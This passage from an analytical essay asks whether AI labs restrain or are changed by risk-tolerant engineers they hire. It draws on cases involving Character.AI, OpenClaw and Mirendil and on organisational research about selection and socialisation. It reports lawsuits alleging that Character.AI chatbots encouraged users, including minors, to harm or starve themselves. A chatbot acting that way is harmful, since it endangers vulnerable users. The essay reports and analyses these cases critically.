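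Competition cannot explain everything, because labs facing the same rivals sometimes act differently. In 2022, Anthropic kept the first Claude for safety research while OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public. People also decide how seriously to take a rival, and a lab full of builders may see a threat when more cautious managers would think they had time for another month of tests. And a lab that wanted to launch early for its own reasons would probably still blame its competitors.

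If Ellen's history is correct and a few researchers at OpenAI started the race by insisting on a much larger model, then individuals once mattered a great deal, and these researchers helped create the competition that now seems to leave labs no choice. Individuals may matter less today, because several well-funded companies are training models of similar strength and would carry on if any one researcher left.

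The argument about competition predicts that labs with very different staff will shorten their tests at about the same time, soon after a rival's launch or before a large fundraising round. If capture matters more, the changes should follow the arrival or promotion of particular builders and be greatest in the teams those builders run.

People who expect labs to moderate builders, people who fear capture and people who put competition first disagree about five questions:

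1. If the lab had not hired the builder, what would he have made elsewhere, and who would have filled the job he took and the one he left?
2. Do builders act more cautiously after joining the lab than they would have acted somewhere else?
3. Does the lab take more risks because of the people it hired, or would its founders, growth and rivals have produced the same change without them?
4. Who has the power to delay or stop a training run or a release, and do they use it when waiting is expensive?
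5. When cautious and risk-tolerant staff disagree about the lab's direction, which of them leave?

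## What the builders would have done elsewhere

The effect of hiring a builder depends on what happens to the work she leaves as well as what she does at the lab. Suppose, using invented numbers, that her own project does 10 units of harm a year while she runs it, and her work inside the lab, with its tests and reviews, does 4. If her deputy takes over the project and it still does 7, hiring her removes 3 units and adds 4, so total harm rises by 1. If the project closes without her, hiring her removes 10 and adds 4, so total harm falls by 6.

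In both versions she behaves the same way at the lab, and much more carefully than she did outside. Hiring her does good only if the harm from the project she left falls by more than the 4 units she adds at the lab, which here means from 10 to below 6. A deputy more reckless than she was could even push it above 10. Someone who looked only at her would approve of the hire in both versions, because her own harm falls from 10 to 4.

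The effect of hiring her also depends on whom the lab would otherwise have hired. If that engineer's work would have done 3 units of harm, hiring her adds only 1, and the hire is worth making even if her deputy carries on her old work and does 7 units of harm. But the other engineer then works somewhere else, perhaps for a less careful company. Nobody can trace these moves very far, so any estimate of a hire's effect has to stop after one or two steps.

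The argument for hiring builders is therefore stronger for founders whose projects depend on them than for employees. A large company that loses an engineer can usually hire another. Southern (2026) reports in *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* that two of Google's best-known AI researchers left for OpenAI and Anthropic within a week in June 2026. Their departures may have slowed Google's work but are unlikely to have stopped it.

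Founders can also become replaceable as their projects grow. In its first months, a project may be one person and some code, but once it has users, staff and investors, other people have reasons to keep it going. It may well need to reach that stage before a lab will pay a fortune for its founder. PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs* counts at least six licence deals by large technology companies since early 2024. The start-ups left behind often struggled to survive. The coding start-up Windsurf falls somewhere between the two versions of the example, because Google hired its leaders in a $2.4 billion deal but another company, Cognition, then bought the rest of the business.

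### Noam Shazeer and Character.AI

Noam Shazeer joined Google in 2000. In 2017 he and seven others published the paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's large language models. He later helped develop a chatbot called Meena, which outperformed similar systems in 2020, but Google thought it too risky to release, according to *刚刚，OpenAI把Transformer作者挖走了* (2026), on the Chinese business site Huxiu. In 2021 Shazeer and a colleague, Daniel De Freitas, left Google and founded Character.AI, where users talk to companion chatbots made mostly by other users. Investors valued it at more than $1 billion by March 2023, when it had no revenue, according to Harrison Dupré's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026).

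Few builders have shown as clearly as Shazeer that they would release a product sooner than their employer. He wanted to launch a chatbot, Google refused, and he left and launched one himself. We know less about how many safeguards he was willing to do without. The best evidence comes from a lawsuit that Megan Garcia brought against Character.AI, its two founders and Google. Her 14-year-old son had died by suicide in February 2024, while Shazeer still ran the company, after long and intimate conversations with its chatbots. In May 2025 a judge let most of her claims proceed and pointed to the app's alleged lack of age checks and reporting tools. The parties then settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. Moen (2026) reviewed the court records in *ai chatbot lawsuits* and found that no court had held any chatbot company liable for a death or injury by late October 2026.

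Google rehired both founders in August 2024, two months before Garcia sued. It paid a reported $2.7 billion in a deal that also licensed some of Character.AI's technology, and Shazeer became a co-leader of Gemini, Google's main AI model, according to Fortune (2026). Dozens of other employees joined Google with the founders.

After Google hired Shazeer, Character.AI largely gave up building its own large language models because it could not keep pace with richer competitors. It concentrated on its companion app, which was popular with people aged 13 to 25 (Capital Brief's *Character.ai quits AI model race after $4b Google deal*, relaying an interview with Character.AI's interim chief executive). According to Futurism, it came to rely on open-source models. Hiring Shazeer therefore largely ended the development of new models at Character.AI, but the app that had led to the lawsuits continued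 without him.

Kentucky's attorney general has since sued the company over conversations from 2025, after Shazeer had left. The complaint alleges that chatbots encouraged users, some of them apparently children, to starve or injure themselves. Oberoi (2026) notes in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* that the company has added safety measures since then. Oberoi could not reproduce the behaviour when testing the app in October 2026, which suggests that the app had improved, although one reporter's test cannot show that the problem has gone.

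The biggest change came in October 2025, when Character.AI announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots by 25 November, and would limit their chat time until then (Bloomberg Government, *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots*, 2025). Teenagers had kept access for 15 months after Shazeer left. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) links the decision to the lawsuits and to pressure from regulators. Shazeer would have faced the same pressure if he had stayed, and he might have felt it more as a defendant in Garcia's case. So there is little reason to credit Google's hiring of him with the ban, though his successors may have found it easier to restrict a product they had not invented.

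Character.AI agreed to settle with Garcia and other families in January 2026 and filed for bankruptcy that October. In its statement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company warned that the service would close if nobody made a suitable bid. Two days later, Oregon and a group of other states told the bankruptcy court they had serious concerns about the company's safety and privacy practices (Nguyen, *Attorney General Rayfield Takes Action to Protect Kids and Consumers*, 2026). Their notice suggests that the new safeguards had not satisfied regulators.

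In early December, Character.ai chose a bid of more than $32 million for its app, brand and models, and said the service would continue under its new owner (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). About $24.7 million of that is cash, and a court hearing is due this month, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). State attorneys general have been fighting the sale of users' data. They say the company holds the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors (Harrison Dupré, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, 2026). Shazeer's move to Google did not remove those records, and they may now pass to a company he has never been involved with.

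It is hard to say what would have happened if Google had left Shazeer at Character.AI. According to Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, the company told the bankruptcy court that legal costs had contributed to its failure but that its business would have been unsustainable even without them. If so, the company might have had to stop building models even with Shazeer in charge, and Google prevented less than it appears to have. But Shazeer, who co-invented the Transformer, could probably have raised more money than his successors did and used it to build larger models or reach more teenagers.

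A company that makes an ordinary hire doesn't pay the project the person leaves. Google, however, paid for a licence, and Harrison Dupré calls the $2.7 billion a lifeline for Character.AI. If enough of that money stayed in the company, Google may have helped to keep the chatbots running while taking away the person who had created them. A defence of such a deal on safety grounds has to include any harm the payment made possible.

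At Google, Shazeer worked on a far more capable system than anything Character.AI could afford to build. Under him, Gemini caught up with ChatGPT on many tests, according to Huxiu's *谷歌Transformer之父跳槽OpenAI，沙泽尔究竟在想什么？* (2026). Google might have closed the gap without him, since he was only one of Gemini's leaders. But if he did speed up Gemini's progress, people who think faster AI progress is dangerous would count that as a harm.

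The same article is the best evidence on whether Shazeer changed how Google releases AI. It reports that after he returned, new conversational products still needed approval from several departments, and each round of changes could take months, much longer than was usual in the industry. If that is right, his arrival did not end the reviews, and Google moderated him by making him wait, as it had before. But the article is one journalist's explanation of why he left, and slow reviews are central to that explanation. Better evidence would be how long comparable Gemini models spent in safety review before and after August 2024, and how many objections managers overruled. Even then, any change might be due more to who was running Google DeepMind than to Shazeer.

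In June 2026, less than two years after returning, he left Google again to lead OpenAI's research on model architecture. Huxiu's writer thinks OpenAI attracted him because it releases new technology to users quickly. His announcement did not give that reason, but called leaving a difficult decision and praised his colleagues at Google. The article also describes a dispute over his internal posts, some of which Google deleted, so he may have had motives unrelated to the speed of releases. His new job is in research, and he may have no say over when OpenAI launches anything.

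Google DeepMind is the least clear example of a safety-focused lab, so this case doesn't show how Anthropic would have handled Shazeer. It does show that a product can continue for years after its founder leaves. Shazeer was about as hard to replace as any researcher in the field, but the companion app could stay online without someone of his ability because it needed only servers, a language model that anyone could download, and the millions of people who already had accounts.

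### Peter Steinberger and OpenClaw

Peter Steinberger's project was even easier to continue without him. In late 2025 he released the AI agent now called OpenClaw (earlier names included Clawdbot), which can manage a person's email, calendar and messages. It is open source, so anyone may copy and change the code. Within weeks, more than 100,000 people had starred it on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. He joined OpenAI in February 2026, and OpenClaw passed to a foundation that OpenAI supports, according to The Next Web's *Peter Steinberger joins OpenAI*.

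No employer could have shut OpenClaw down by hiring Steinberger. If the foundation had closed the next day, other programmers could have carried on from their own copies. But the hire may have kept him from building a company around OpenClaw. Such a company might have added features faster than volunteers do, with investors pressing it to grow. It might also have paid for a security team, which a side project usually cannot. Whether OpenAI prevented harm by hiring him depends largely on whether the speed and investor pressure would have mattered more than the security team, which nobody can observe because he never founded the company.

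The agent was dangerous mainly because it could read someone's messages and act on them, so an attacker who gained control of it could do damage. The Next Web warned that attackers could exploit badly configured agents with access to sensitive accounts, and argued that the project needed a foundation with careful oversight as it grew. The article describes a risk in the design, but does not report how many people the agent had harmed before Steinberger left or whether the foundation has since reduced the danger.

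A fair comparison would list the serious flaws that researchers found in OpenClaw before and after February 2026, and how long its maintainers took to fix them. It would also have to allow for the software's popularity, because more users give attackers more reason to look for flaws and bring more volunteers who look for them too. The count could therefore rise while the code was getting safer. A fall in the count would not show that Steinberger had been careless, because young software tends to have problems that later versions fix.

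Steinberger's move to OpenAI did not slow his work on agents, and he did not intend it to. He said he chose OpenAI because he wanted to bring agents to a wide audience as quickly as possible, and thought its research, infrastructure and products offered the best way to do so. Sam Altman said he expected personal agents to become an important part of OpenAI's products. Wanting to reach people quickly does not prove that Steinberger would skip safeguards, since he could still test carefully. But OpenAI attracted him by offering to increase his reach, which is the opposite of restraint unless its reviews make the agents much safer.

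OpenAI has also given Steinberger resources that few independent programmers could afford. *OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger claims he spent $10 million in tokens* (Cawley, 2026) reports that in October 2026 he said he had used $10 million worth of tokens in a single month. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and AI companies charge by the number used. The figure shows how much more computing he can use at OpenAI, but not what he has shipped or whether OpenAI has ever delayed one of his launches for a safety test.

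Suppose, again with invented numbers, that OpenClaw did 5 units of harm a year under Steinberger and does 4 under the foundation. For the hire to reduce total harm, OpenAI's reviews would have to keep the harm from everything he builds there below 1 unit a year, which would be hard because he is working on products with a much larger audience. If he would otherwise have turned OpenClaw into a fast-growing company that did 20 units of harm a year, the limit would be 16 units, which is easy to meet. Gavriel Cohen's view that the hire was probably best for everyone may be right, but it depends on a guess about whether Steinberger would have built such a company and how much harm it would have done.

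### From Anthropic to Mirendil

Behnam Neyshabur and Harsh Mehta moved in the opposite direction, from a safety-focused lab to a start-up. They met at Google in 2019, joined Anthropic in late 2024 and left in December 2025, according to Dina's *Mirendil raises $200M to build AI that improves AI* (2026). At Anthropic, Neyshabur helped run a team that was trying to create an AI scientist, and Mehta started and led a project to automate AI research, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Mirendil raises $1 billion to automate AI research* (2026).

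Their company, Mirendil, announced in June 2026 that it had raised $200 million at a $1 billion valuation, though it had no product. It wants to sell AI that does the work of an AI researcher, such as designing experiments, evaluating models and running the next round of training. The large labs already use AI this way, but their terms of service forbid customers from using the labs' models to do the same. Mirendil plans to offer the process to other organisations, and gives the example of a university biology lab that needs a model for finding drug targets but has no machine-learning team.

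In November Mirendil raised another $1 billion, at a reported valuation of $5 billion. *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch* (Rojas, 2026) lists Google among the investors. Neyshabur and Mehta had both worked at Google, which now helps fund their research but no longer supervises it.

In *Mirendil*, Hamid (2026) explains why his firm, Kleiner Perkins, co-led the first investment in the company. He expects the lab that automates AI research to build something "capable of continually improving itself toward any goal you point it at". Since he was explaining an investment, this is a statement of ambition. Mirendil's work so far is more modest. In a project it described in October, AI agents ran experiments to help train a coding model, while a human researcher chose which ideas to pursue and which results to trust. If Hamid's ambition came true, Mirendil would be selling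 recursive self-improvement to customers who might have no safety team.

Neither founder is known to have wanted fewer safeguards than Anthropic did. They worked there on something Anthropic treats as central to its future, so they may not count as risk-tolerant builders. But their case shows how briefly a lab may control what its researchers do. Anthropic's policies applied to their work for about a year. Since then, Mirendil has decided what to build, whom to sell it to and what to test first.

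Anthropic may also have made the start-up easier to found. According to MoveTheNeedle.news, Kleiner Perkins traced the idea for Mirendil to the founders' work at larger labs. Investors who put $200 million into a company with no product are mostly betting on its people, and leading a project to automate research at Anthropic must have made the founders more attractive. But Neyshabur had already spent more than five years at Google's parent company, where he co-led research on reasoning for Gemini. He might have been able to raise a large sum in 2024, before Anthropic hired him.

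If he and Mehta would otherwise have founded Mirendil in 2024, Anthropic delayed it by about a year, but if they would have stayed at Google, hiring them may have led to a company that would not otherwise exist. Their motives for leaving would help show which is more likely. They left to build something rather than over safety concerns, and their company now does for customers what Mehta's team did for Anthropic. That suggests the idea took shape at Anthropic, at least in part.

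Anthropic could continue the work after they left. According to SiliconANGLE's *Mirendil raises $200M to speed up scientific research with AI* (2026), Mehta helped launch the lab's efforts to automate parts of its own research, and nothing suggests that Anthropic ended those efforts. At least two organisations now do this work, up from one. People who think a few powerful labs should not keep such tools to themselves may welcome that, while people who fear recursive self-improvement will see it as a harm resulting from the original hire.

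### How long the hire lasts

The example at the start of this section covered one year. Suppose it runs for four, and that the builder's project closes when she joins the lab, which is the assumption most favourable to hiring her. She would do 40 units of harm outside the lab and 16 inside it, so the lab prevents 24 if she stays. If she leaves after one year and restarts the project, she does 4 units at the lab and 30 afterwards, so the lab prevents only 6. If she also learns enough at the lab to make the restarted project more powerful, so that it does 12 units a year, the total is 40 and the lab prevents nothing.

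This arithmetic treats harm as equally bad in every year. A year's delay may be worth more if it gives researchers time to find better safeguards, or legislators time to pass a law that binds her new company. She may also take some of the lab's habits with her and run the project more carefully than she would have before. But a lab that counts on either effect is no longer relying on its own power to restrain her.

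J. Daniel Kim, who studies how companies hire, has measured how often people leave after a larger company buys their start-up. He used US Census Bureau records that match workers to their employers, which let him follow people from one job to another. The data covered 3,700 acquisitions, 230,000 acquired workers and 1.6 million regular hires from 1990 to 2011, according to his own summary, republished by Recruiting News Network. He compared the acquired workers with other new hires rather than with the buyer's long-serving staff, because new employees leave more often whether or not they joined through an acquisition.

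An early version of *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy* found that 33% of acquired workers left within a year, compared with 12% of regular hires with similar skills and experience, Somers reports in *Your acquired hires are leaving. Here’s why*. The published version also found significantly higher turnover among acquired workers.

Kim's (2020) explanation in *Organizational Mismatch* is that acquired workers did not choose their new employer. A regular hire meets the people at a company and decides whether to accept the job. Kim points out that most employees of a start-up have no say in whether it is sold or to whom, so some end up at a company they would never have joined. An engineer who chose a start-up because it released products every week might be especially unhappy at a lab that makes her wait for months. If so, the people who most need restraining would be among the first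 to leave, though Kim did not measure attitudes to risk.

Kim's numbers need adjusting for AI labs because they describe the staff of American start-ups before 2012. Founders usually negotiate the sale and may lose money if they leave early, though Shazeer negotiated his own return to Google and still left in under two years. Licence deals also differ from acquisitions. The employees who followed Shazeer were presumably free to stay at Character.AI, so on Kim's explanation we would expect fewer of them to leave early. His figure for regular hires may be too low for today's leading AI researchers, who constantly receive offers. Neyshabur and Mehta joined Anthropic without any acquisition and stayed for about a year.

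How much restraint is lost when an acquired engineer leaves a cautious lab also depends on where they go. Little is lost if they join another cautious lab. But Kim (2024), as summarized in *The Challenge of Retaining Startup Talent After an Acquisition*, found that many departing employees start new ventures, some of which compete directly with the company that bought their old one. His example is Hybritech, a biotechnology company that the drug maker Eli Lilly bought. Former Hybritech employees went on to build several companies that competed with Lilly. A lab that buys a start-up to remove a rival could likewise end up with several new rivals, run by people who now know how the lab works.

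Kim also found that the gap in departure rates between acquired workers and regular hires was smaller when the founders stayed, when the workers had been at the start-up for a long time, and when the buyer kept the start-up as a separate unit. He attributes this to the value of what the team had built up together, which a merger can destroy.

That finding suggests a safety-focused lab may find it hard both to keep an acquired team and to change how it works. If the lab keeps the team together under its old founder, with its own office and way of working, more of the team will probably stay. But they will work with the same people as before, and may see the lab's safety staff only when a product is nearly ready to launch. If the lab scatters the engineers among its own teams, they will meet more people who are used to waiting for tests, but more of the engineers may leave before they learn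 to wait too.

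## Whether organisations change the people they hire

A lab that spreads an acquired team among its own engineers hopes the newcomers will pick up its habits. A few years later, nearly all its engineers may wait patiently for safety tests only because the impatient ones have left, and managers may mistakenly conclude that the lab taught the others patience.

A hypothetical lab hires 100 engineers. Half want to test each new model for twelve weeks and half for two, so the average is seven weeks. If 40 of those who want the shorter test leave within two years and nobody changes their mind, the average among the remaining 60 is more than ten weeks. The lab's staff is now more cautious, but the lab has not made any of them more cautious, and the 40 who left still want only two weeks of testing in their new jobs.

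This kind of selection can still protect a lab from capture, because impatient people leave before they gain much influence. But it does not support the argument for hiring risk-tolerant builders, which depends on the lab changing how they behave. Researchers can separate selection from socialisation by following the same people over time, including those who leave, or by randomly assigning people to different conditions.

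### How staff become alike without changing

The psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued in 1987 that the people in an organisation make it what it is. In his *attraction-selection-attrition* model, people apply to organisations they expect to suit them, the organisations pick the applicants who seem to fit, and those who turn out not to fit tend to leave. Each round leaves the staff more alike, and the next applicants judge the organisation by the people who have stayed. AURA Lab's *Attraction-Selection-Attrition Framework*, a university guide to the model, uses it to explain why workplaces feel distinctive and "self-perpetuating". Founders have a lasting influence in this model because they choose the first employees, who then help choose the next.

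The cycle can work without changing anyone. A lab whose founders fear advanced AI will attract worried applicants, favour them at interview (Anthropic's culture interview is one such filter) and lose many of the unworried people it hires. If Schneider is right, most risk-tolerant builders will never apply to such a lab, will fail the interview or will soon leave. A lab that wants to make such people more cautious therefore has to relax its filter on purpose, which loses some of the filter's protection.

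The first step, attraction, may be weaker than the model suggests. *Do People Make the Place?* tested it by comparing people who had job offers from the same two organisations but chose differently. The two groups differed in their need for achievement, roughly how strongly they wanted to excel, but not in any of the other needs measured. This is only weak support for the idea that different organisations attract different kinds of people. The result does not show whom organisations pick or who later leaves, so the rest of the model could still hold.

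If the same is true of AI, engineers who apply to a leading lab may have little in common except strong ambition. A founder who wants tens of thousands of chips could be equally happy at Anthropic or at its least careful rival. In that case, a cautious lab can't rely on its reputation to keep risk-tolerant builders away, and has to identify them in interviews or change them after they join.

### What happened to new auditors

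*Matching People and Organizations* (Chatman, 1991) tracked the early careers of 171 entry-level auditors at eight of the largest accounting firms in the United States, looking for both selection and socialisation in the same group. It measured fit by comparing each auditor's values with the firm's. An auditor who cared most about precision would fit well at a firm that prized precision, and badly at one that prized winning clients.

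Chatman found some support for three predictions. Recruits whose values matched the firm's when they arrived adjusted to it more quickly. Recruits who went through the most vigorous socialisation fitted the firm's values better than other recruits. Recruits whose values matched the firm's most closely were more satisfied, intended to stay longer, and did.

Chatman concluded that selection and socialisation each create part of the fit between a person and an organisation. The auditors who fitted best stayed longest, as Schneider's model predicts, so anyone who surveyed only long-serving staff would overestimate how much the firms had changed people. But the link between vigorous socialisation and fit suggests that the firms did change some of their recruits. This is not proof, because she only observed ordinary careers. An auditor who already liked a firm might have gone to more of its training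 sessions and dinners, which would then have looked more effective than they were.

The study also concerned values, whereas moderating builders means changing what they do. An engineer can come to share a lab's concern about dangerous AI and still decide that a particular model is safe enough to release. And socialisation will make newcomers less careful if they learn from it that the lab promotes people who launch on time.

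### How newcomers learn the rules

Some ways of bringing people into an organisation change them more than others. The organisational researchers John Van Maanen and Edgar Schein set out the best-known theory of these differences in 1979, after circulating it as a working paper, *Toward a theory of organizational socialization* (1977). They described six dimensions of "socialisation tactics". QIC-WD's *Organizational Socialization*, a research summary for employers, uses the same six. Later researchers often group one end of each dimension as "institutionalised" and the other as "individualised".

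| Dimension | Institutionalised | Individualised | What a star hire with his own team probably meets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company | Newcomers train together | Each newcomer learns alone | His old colleagues, but few other newcomers |
| Setting | A formal programme, apart from experienced staff | Trial and error on the job | Work from the first day |
| Steps | A known sequence leads to the full role | The steps are unclear | The full role at once |
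| Timing | A fixed timetable | No timetable | No timetable |
| Guidance | Someone who has done the job shows the newcomer how | Nobody has done the job before | A job the lab created for him |
| Identity | The organisation affirms who the newcomer already is | It tries to strip that identity away | Praise for what he has already built |

Ashforth and Saks, in *Socialization tactics* (1996), asked business school graduates about their new jobs after four months and again after ten. Graduates whose employers used more institutionalised tactics tried less to change how their jobs were done, and changed less. They also reported less stress and less confusion about their roles, felt more committed to their employers and were less inclined to quit. Those whose employers used more individualised tactics rated their own performance more highly.

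A lab that wants a builder to accept its release rules would therefore do better to put him through a formal programme with other newcomers, under someone who has taken models through safety review before. That programme might also make him less likely to leave. But it could discourage him from changing anything else, and the lab probably hired him because he does things differently. Some of those differences may be harmless or even useful. The programme could, for example, discourage him from inventing a better safety test.

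The graduates reported both their training and their behaviour themselves, so those who enjoyed their jobs may have described both more favourably. Organisations may also use formal programmes mainly for jobs that leave little room for innovation, in which case the jobs would explain some of the conformity.

A star hire who arrives with his own team will probably meet individualised tactics on the first five dimensions. The first, whether newcomers are trained alone or together, is slightly misleading here because he has company. Graduates who train together learn the employer's ways and can correct one another, but members of an acquired team can reassure each other that the lab's reviews are excessive. A newcomer learning on the job would usually work with experienced staff, but a founder surrounded by his own engineers may be the most experienced person in the room.

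His treatment will be institutionalised only on the last dimension, because the lab is likely to welcome him for what he has already done. That welcome may make him loyal and keen to please his new colleagues, but it may equally persuade him that the lab wants him to keep working as he did at his last company, where he released early.

A lab could give a risk-tolerant builder the same introduction as everyone else. He might spend six months working under the person who runs release reviews before he has any say over launches. A new graduate would probably accept those terms, but a founder with three other offers may not, and a lab that fears losing him has a reason to drop them.

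### The bankers and the coin tosses

An experiment can rule out selection more cleanly than a study of careers. In *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*, Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014) tested whether the culture of banking makes people dishonest. Bankers might cheat more than other workers because banking attracts cheats, so the researchers compared bankers with other bankers. They recruited 128 employees of a large international bank, who had worked in the industry for an average of 11.5 years.

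A computer randomly divided the bankers into two groups. One group answered seven questions about their work, such as which bank employed them, and the other answered seven about unrelated matters, such as how much television they watched. The work questions were meant to bring the bankers' professional identity to mind, and a word puzzle suggested that they did. For example, bankers given the last four letters of "broker" could write that word or "smoker". Bank-related words made up 36% of answers in the group asked about work and 26% in the other.

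Each banker then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results online. A winning toss was worth about $20, and the bankers knew in advance whether heads or tails would win. To imitate the competition in banking, the researchers paid a banker only if their winnings at least matched those of a randomly chosen person from an earlier trial. The researchers could not identify individual liars, but an honest group should win about half its tosses.

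The bankers who had answered questions about television reported wins on 51.6% of tosses, which is close enough to half for chance to explain. Those who had answered questions about their jobs reported wins on 58.2%. An honest group would expect to lose about 50 of every 100 tosses, so these bankers misreported about eight of every 50 losses, or roughly 16%. Cohn and colleagues estimate that 26% of them cheated.

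Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group contained more dishonest people. Reminding 133 employees from other industries of their work had no significant effect, and neither did asking 222 students about banking. These results make it less likely that thinking about any job, or about money, was enough to cause the cheating. The bankers reminded of their work also agreed more strongly that social status depends mainly on financial success, which may partly explain the cheating.

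Stöckl (2015) argued that the experiment's design allows another interpretation: the bankers' behaviour after the reminder was in keeping with their profession. Even if he is right, the reminder changed what they did. That matters more for a lab, because the same engineer might be careful in one setting and careless in another.

In their summary for the University of Zurich, the researchers report similar results among 80 employees of other banks, but say that only a random sample of the whole industry could show whether banking in general has a culture that tolerates dishonesty.

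Later research did not find the effect elsewhere. *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty* (Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo, 2019) repeated the coin task with 620 bankers in the Asia-Pacific region and 148 in the Middle East. Some people in both places seem to have cheated, but those who had answered questions about their work did not cheat significantly more than the others. The Asia-Pacific sample was nearly five times as large as the original one, so an effect as big as the first should have been easy to detect. About 30% of the Asia-Pacific bankers said they knew of similar research. Among the rest, the two groups reported averages of 5.3 and 5.2 wins out of ten, a much smaller gap than the original 5.8 and 5.2.

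The Middle Eastern result is harder to interpret because the word puzzles gave no sign that the questions had brought banking to mind. Rahwan and colleagues suspected that the puzzles were at fault. Many people wrote "cooker", a local word for a stove, where the intended answer was "broker". In the group that had answered the work questions, only two of the 71 people wrote "stock", while 47 wrote "clock". These bankers worked for a commercial bank and may not have been thinking about shares.

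The banks that took part may also have been unusually honest. The researchers approached 27 financial institutions, many of which worried about what the study would reveal. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation*, 14 of the 27 were investment banks, and only two commercial banks agreed. The researchers expected that only banks with a sound culture had agreed to take part. So the first result may hold only for some banks, which would fit the idea that the particular workplace matters. That result could also have been partly luck. A similar experiment at AI labs would face the same problem, because the labs with the most to hide would be the least likely to agree.

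The original bankers also took part in a second task, described in *Do Professional Norms in the Banking Industry Favor Risk-taking?* (Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal, 2017). Each person received $200 and could keep it or invest any part of it. An investment had a 50% chance of paying back two and a half times the stake and a 50% chance of paying nothing. The average return was $1.25 for every dollar invested, and people more willing to take risks would invest more. Surprisingly, those who had answered questions about their jobs invested over 20% less than the others. The result was similar among 142 employees of several other banks.

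The reminder that apparently made the first group of bankers more willing to cheat also made them more careful with their own money. A lab that judged them by their investments would have thought they had become safer employees, and it could make the same mistake about a builder who becomes more careful with its budget. The investment task also couldn't measure carelessness about risks to other people, because the bankers' choices affected only themselves.

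The experiments measured what people did within minutes of answering a few questions, whereas a job lasts much longer. Still, they raise the possibility that a builder could follow a lab's norms at work but keep his old ones and return to them when he leaves.

Cohn and colleagues recommended that banks find out when employees make decisions that test their honesty and remind them of the rules at those moments. A lab could do something similar by asking whoever wants to launch a model to write down, just before the decision, who could be hurt and which tests are unfinished. Nobody knows whether this would work on a founder who has answered such questions many times and launched anyway.

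### Islamist parties and binding votes

Political scientists have similarly asked whether radical parties become more moderate once they can take part in elections and parliaments. Schwedler (2011), in *Can Islamists Become Moderates?*, reviews this research, including her own comparison of two Islamist parties in the 1990s. Jordan's Islamic Action Front became more open to other views and worked routinely with leftists and liberals. Yemen's Islah party did not change in the same way, although both parties took part in politics and had reasons to cooperate with others. Schwedler attributes the difference to what happened inside the parties. The Jordanian party held long debates about whether its religious principles allowed it to take part, then voted, and even the losers abided by the result. Islah was more divided and had no such debates about its core beliefs. If labs work the same way,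 builders are more likely to change if they have to argue about release rules in terms of what they believe, and then accept decisions they voted against. But Schwedler also asks whether a party moderates because its members change their minds or because one faction defeats another, and some of the researchers she reviews think that those who appear to moderate were often moderates already. It is therefore hard to tell socialisation from selection within parties too.

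### Junior recruits and famous founders

Chatman studied auditors in entry-level jobs, and Ashforth and Saks studied recent business school graduates. People in their first jobs have few working habits to give up, expect their employer to teach them, and need a good reference. Socialisation should work best on such people, so the results probably overstate how much a lab can change an established builder.

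The bankers in each of the three groups averaged between ten and sixteen years of experience. But most were ordinary employees who worked within rules that others had written, and the experiments did not test whether a bank could change someone powerful enough to rewrite those rules.

A famous founder is probably the hardest person for a lab to change. He has become rich or admired by trusting his own judgement, often when cautious people told him to wait. His managers may hesitate to correct him, especially if they recruited him by promising that he could work in his own way. Change is still possible. Schwedler describes compelling evidence, from Carrie Rosefsky Wickham's study of Egypt's Wasat Party, that two Islamists became more moderate over several decades. But a founder may not stay at a lab that long. Shazeer stayed at Google for less than two years after returning.

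The lab will keep hiring junior engineers, the people an organisation can most easily shape, and some of them will join the founder's team. But the founder will be the one who shows them how long to test a model and when to stop arguing with the safety staff. James March's model of organisational learning, in which newcomers and the organisation learn from each other, also allows for the founder to influence the lab.

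## Whether new people change the organisation

Rapid hiring can make a lab's staff less cautious overall before the lab has time to persuade the newcomers to be more careful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab employs 1,000 people and 80% of them put caution first, meaning they would rather miss a launch date than cut a safety test short. The lab then hires 4,000 more people, 40% of whom feel the same way, and nobody leaves. The share of employees who put caution first falls from 80% to 48%, or 2,400 of 5,000.

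The lab could try to win over the 2,400 new hires who do not put caution first. If it persuades a quarter of them, the share of staff who put caution first rises to 60%. To get back to 80%, it would have to persuade two thirds of them, or 1,600 people. Chatman's study of auditors suggests that employers change some of their recruits, but it gives no reason to expect change on that scale.

Departures also raise the share of staff who put caution first. If half of those 2,400 people leave and the lab does not replace them, the share is 63%. If the lab replaces them from the same pool of applicants, it is only 58%, because most of the replacements don't put caution first either.

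Now suppose instead that the newcomers persuade a quarter of the original 800 cautious employees to stop being cautious. The cautious share drops to 44%, only four points lower than growth alone would have left it. Growth caused nearly all of the drop, but someone who compared staff surveys from before and after the hiring might think the newcomers had converted the old staff.

The arithmetic counts every employee equally and does not show whether anyone's views affect a launch. That depends on whether the lab adopts rules from its newcomers, how many newcomers are needed to overturn a habit, and how much influence one senior person has.

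### An organisation that learns from its staff

In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991), the Stanford organisation theorist James March used a computer simulation to study mutual learning.

1. There is an outside reality, which consists of 30 facts. Each is either 1 or −1, and the computer chooses at random.
2. Each of 50 employees starts with a random belief about every fact: 1, −1 or 0, which means no opinion.
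3. The organisation has a *code*, its store of accepted beliefs. In a real company, these would be its procedures, norms and rules. The code starts with no opinion on anything.
4. Employees learn from the code. Whenever the code has an opinion that differs from an employee's, the employee adopts it with a fixed probability in each period. This probability is the rate of socialisation.
5. The code learns from the employees who are right about more facts than it is. If most of them disagree with it about something, it may switch to their view. A second rate sets how readily it does so, and a larger majority makes a switch more likely.

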